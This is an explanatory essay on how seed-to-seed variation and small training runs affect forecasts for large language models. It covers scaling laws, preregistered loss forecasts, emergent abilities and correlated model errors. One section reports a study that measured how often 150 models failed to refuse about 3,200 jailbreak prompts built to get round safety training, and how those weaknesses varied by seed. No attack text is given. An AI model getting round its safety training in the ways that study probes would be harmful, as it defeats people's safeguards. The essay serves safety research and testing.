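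The error range researchers usually report for a test reflects only the choice of questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) put that error at 3.4 percentage points for a 1,000-question test, and found that repeating the training with new seeds caused about twice as much variation.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied how models refuse harmful requests in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with 75 models of 1 billion weights each, produced by three training runs on each of 25 datasets. They trained two copies of each model on the same safety examples, in different orders, and measured how often the resulting 150 models failed to refuse about 3,200 prompts designed to get round that training.

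| What two models had in common | Correlation between their weaknesses |
|---|---|
| The same original run | 0.984 |
| The same data, but different seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 |

Changing the seed therefore had almost as much effect on which prompts worked as changing the data. Chang and colleagues also repeated one of the original runs twice with the same seed on different hardware. The correlation between models from these three runs was only 0.844, so even the same seed did not fully reproduce the original weaknesses.

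### Whether the spread carries over

Researchers who use a climate ensemble have to assume that the simulated Earth varies as much as the real one. Small training runs are real rather than simulated, but a developer who uses their spread as the error range for a large run has to assume that the spread stays the same or changes in a known way as models grow. This assumption is common. *ReScraper* (2026) measured the variation between seeds only at its smallest model size, 400 million weights, and describes this as usual practice.

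The evidence for the assumption is mixed. Chang and colleagues compared the first two correlations in the table at three model sizes. The gap between them was 0.20 for models with 150 million weights, 0.21 for 300 million and 0.17 for 1 billion, so it changed little over a sevenfold range of sizes. But in PolyPythias, the only runs that failed were of models with more than 160 million weights.

Researchers seldom have enough large runs to compare. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) used three seeds for most of its models with up to 3.1 billion weights, and calls such repetition uncommon at this scale. Under one setting, one of the three runs failed to converge. Chang and colleagues mention ten runs of models with 7 billion weights that each took about 15,000 hours of processor time.

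In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with 1 billion weights, ten with different starting weights and ten with the data in different orders. Tests whose scores varied more between the last checkpoints of one run usually also varied more between runs. The variation between checkpoints accounted for 82% of the differences between tests in their sensitivity to starting weights, and 86% of the differences in their sensitivity to data order. If the same relationship holds for larger models, developers could use the last checkpoints of a single large run to identify its least reliable scores.

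### Extending a curve

To predict the loss of a large run, developers usually fit a scaling law. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the common form

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α),

where *C* is the amount of computation. L∞ is a floor that no amount of computation would get below, *A* sets the height of the curve above the floor, and α determines how fast it falls. Developers often train models of several sizes for each amount of computation, keep the lowest loss, and choose the three constants that bring the curve closest to these results.

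Suppose runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of computation have losses of 3.50, 3.10 and 2.78. The fitted floor is 1.50, and the loss above it falls by a fifth with every tenfold increase in computation. For a run with 100,000 units, a thousand times more than the largest so far, the predicted loss is 1.50 + 2.00 × 0.8⁵, or 2.16. If the third run had ended at 2.79 because of its random seed, the fitted floor would have been 1.72 and the prediction 2.22. An error of 0.01 in one small run would therefore have changed the forecast by 0.06. More small runs would reduce this error.

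Such forecasts can be very accurate. König and colleagues recount that in 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion weights from runs that used 1,000 times less computation. More recently, the open research project Marin published a forecast for a model with 25 billion weights before training it, according to its *About Delphi*. Marin based the forecast on runs that used about 300 times less computation, and the model's final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast.

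Prediction accuracy depended heavily on the method. *Meta Models* (2026) later fitted several kinds of model to 81 of Marin's smaller runs and compared their predictions with seven larger runs. The average error was 0.149 for a standard scaling law, 0.009 for the best new method and 0.018 for Marin's own forecast. Marin's forecast is the more convincing success because Marin made it in advance, and it is easier to find a method that works once the results are known.

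Marin also registered a predicted loss of 2.252 for a later model with 129 billion weights. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports that the model reached a lower loss, which is better performance but still a forecast error.

### When small runs mislead

König and colleagues cite several groups who found that a scaling law held only as long as the mix of training data stayed the same. *InfoLaw* (2026) addressed this by including the mix in the law, and predicted the loss with an average error of 0.15% for new mixes and for models with up to 7 billion weights. Such a law helps only with the changes it includes.

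*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a less encouraging record. Reliance on small models led to discrepancies between major studies of scaling laws, and a 2025 survey found that published estimates were hard to reproduce and that laws based on small models were unreliable. Even this record could look too good, because failures may go unpublished unless developers register their forecasts in advance, as Marin did.

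Developers often only need to know which of two datasets is better. Heineman and colleagues checked whether models with 60 million to 750 million weights ranked 25 datasets in the same order as models with 1 billion. The small models' rankings were more reliable on tests where scores differed widely between models but varied little between checkpoints. The ratio of the spread between models to the variation between checkpoints had a correlation of 0.79 with the accuracy of the rankings, while neither quantity alone predicted accuracy well.

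Some reversals are due to chance. When Chang and colleagues used one model from each of two collections to judge which collection produced more easily broken models, 23% of the comparisons gave the opposite order from the average of six models. The models were all the same size, so scale did not cause these reversals. Other reversals reflect real differences between recipes. König and colleagues cite research in which small models no longer reliably showed which data to choose when other training settings changed. For example, one collection might be better at the learning rate used in the small runs but worse at the rate that suits the large run.

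Small runs are least informative about abilities that small models lack. In Marin's experiments, scores on several tests stayed near chance until the models had used about 10²¹ operations, but the probability they gave to the correct answers was already rising smoothly. Marin therefore forecast that probability first and then used results from other models to convert it into a score. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that one version of this two-step method does not work for a developer training the most capable model in the world, because it needs reference models that are already better than the one being predicted.

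### Abilities that depend on the seed

Even when an ability appears in some small runs, an average over runs can be misleading. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the runs formed two groups, one that did well on the longer numbers and one that did badly. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump.

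The average score is

average = P(success) × score after success + P(failure) × score after failure.

Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed ones 0%. If the success rate rises from 20% to 50% and then 80% as models grow, the average score rises smoothly from 18% to 45% and then 72%, although no model gets any of those scores. A developer who correctly predicts an average of 45% for the next size will still get a model that scores 90% or 0%.

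Some researchers attribute sudden jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which counts an answer with one wrong digit as a complete failure. Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they used a continuous measure of error. They also made 80 versions of a language model with 0.5 billion weights, randomising the last layer of each and training it further on a mixture of news and exam questions. The same split appeared, and many versions never relearned how to answer in the required format. The loss on the training data formed only one group, so an accurate forecast of that loss would not have revealed the split. When the experiment used a model three times larger, every seed succeeded. Randomising one layer takes much less compute than repeating a whole run, but it may not produce the same variation.

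Larger models are not always more consistent. Zhao and colleagues also trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two different grammatical rules. Three-layer models scored about 70% on sentences that distinguished the rules. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some learned the other rule and scored 0%. The spread among the smaller models did not indicate that the larger ones would split this way.

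Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used the PolyPythias checkpoints to find out when emergent capabilities appear. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this, while all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did. The ability appeared suddenly, and the timing depended on the seed, but larger models learned it earlier on average.

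The ability appeared at the same time as a change in attention, the part of the model that determines which earlier words it draws on. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns into the checkpoint just before the change, most of the ability appeared there too. This is good evidence that learning these patterns had been the obstacle, but it does not explain why one seed learned them sooner than another.

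### Comparing public models

Researchers can also look for patterns among published models, many of which are larger than anything they could train themselves. König and colleagues call this the observational approach. Its best-known difficulty is comparing models from different years. Newer models need much less computation to reach a given test score. Better architectures might explain this, but over the same years developers also chose training data that resembled the tests more closely. Researchers cannot separate the two changes unless they know what data each model used, and companies often keep this secret.

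One group tried to compare old and new models fairly by fine-tuning all of them on material related to the test. König and colleagues caution that the scores then measure how well each model adapts to the test rather than what its original training achieved.

Public models also provide fewer independent cases than their number suggests, because many descend from the same original. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) analysed 143 models descended from Qwen2.5-7B. All 143 count as one case for a question about how the developers trained Qwen2.5-7B. The shared parent is an advantage when studying fine-tuning, because two descendants can differ in their fine-tuning but not in their original training. Biologists compare sister species for a similar reason.

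Developers do not always disclose a model's ancestry, but its outputs can provide clues. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) adapted methods from genetics to build a family tree of 111 open and 45 closed models based on how similar their outputs were. The tree matched the known relationships well.

Models from different families can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, those with the same developer or architecture agreed more on their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

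If every pair of models has the same correlation ρ between their errors, the effective sample size for averaging their answers is

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between models estimating unfamiliar quantities, so thirty answers from different models were worth only about 1.65 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models judging the relationship between sentences were worth 2.2 independent ones, and calculated that adding more similar models could not raise this above about 2.6.

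Shared ancestry is only one possible reason for these correlations. In the study of estimates, models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different families. Different developers also train on much of the same web text, and some questions may mislead almost any model. The effective number of independent models also depends on what researchers are measuring. Thirty models that count as fewer than two for estimating quantities could count as more for studying how models refuse requests.

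### Four kinds of validity

König and colleagues judge research designs by four kinds of validity. A design has statistical validity if it provides enough data for a reliable estimate, and internal validity if that estimate reflects a real effect of the treatment. It has external validity if the effect also applies to the model of interest, and construct validity if the experiment measures what the researchers meant to study.

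| Approach | Main threat | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Train a smaller model | External | The better of two data collections at a small size is worse at a large one |
| Use a cheaper treatment or measurement | Construct | Fine-tuning on private text replaces including it in the original training |
| Compare public models | Internal | Newer models differ in both architecture and data |

Small runs work well for the other three kinds, because developers can afford many of them and can change one thing at a time. Comparisons of public models are also limited because few large models are fully documented. Pooling model families in these comparisons can give an average that applies to none of them, since a treatment that helps one family may not help another.

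Researchers often estimate privacy risk by fine-tuning a finished model on the same private text several times and measuring how much of it the model reveals. In the original training, a model may see a passage only once and forget it as training continues. König and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning experiments tend to overestimate the risk, which could lead developers to weaken a model unnecessarily to protect privacy.

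### Forecasting safety

The most accurate forecasts are of loss, which is weak evidence of whether a model is safe. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) looked for trends in risky behaviour among 255 small models. Risks related to capability and influence increased during pretraining, but adversarial risks did not. Training the largest of these models took about 10²⁰ operations. The largest known training run took about five million times as many, so extending the trends to that scale would be a much larger extrapolation than Marin's.

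Chang and colleagues' results suggest that some safety properties are easier to predict than others. The choice of data accounted for 49% of the variation in how often models failed to refuse, the particular run for 32%, and the seed of the safety training for 19%. A single model's failure rate typically differed from the average for its data by 3.4 percentage points, and averaging three runs reduced this error to 2.0 points. Repeated runs can therefore give a useful estimate of the average failure rate, at least for models of the same size.

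Repeated runs are a poor guide to the particular weaknesses of the next model. The most effective type of attack was the same in only 27% of pairs of runs with different seeds, compared with 67% of pairs that shared an original run. Developers therefore need to test each new model directly, even if they have thoroughly tested another one trained on the same data.

Marin forecast the loss of a much larger model and then checked the result, but none of these studies did the same for a safety property. Finding no dangerous behaviour in small runs would also be weak evidence that a large model is safe. If ten runs show no sign of a dangerous behaviour, the probability that another run of the same size will develop it could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To apply this limit to a larger model, developers would also have to assume that the behaviour does not become more likely with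 size. That assumption could be wrong if the behaviour depends on abilities that the small models lack.
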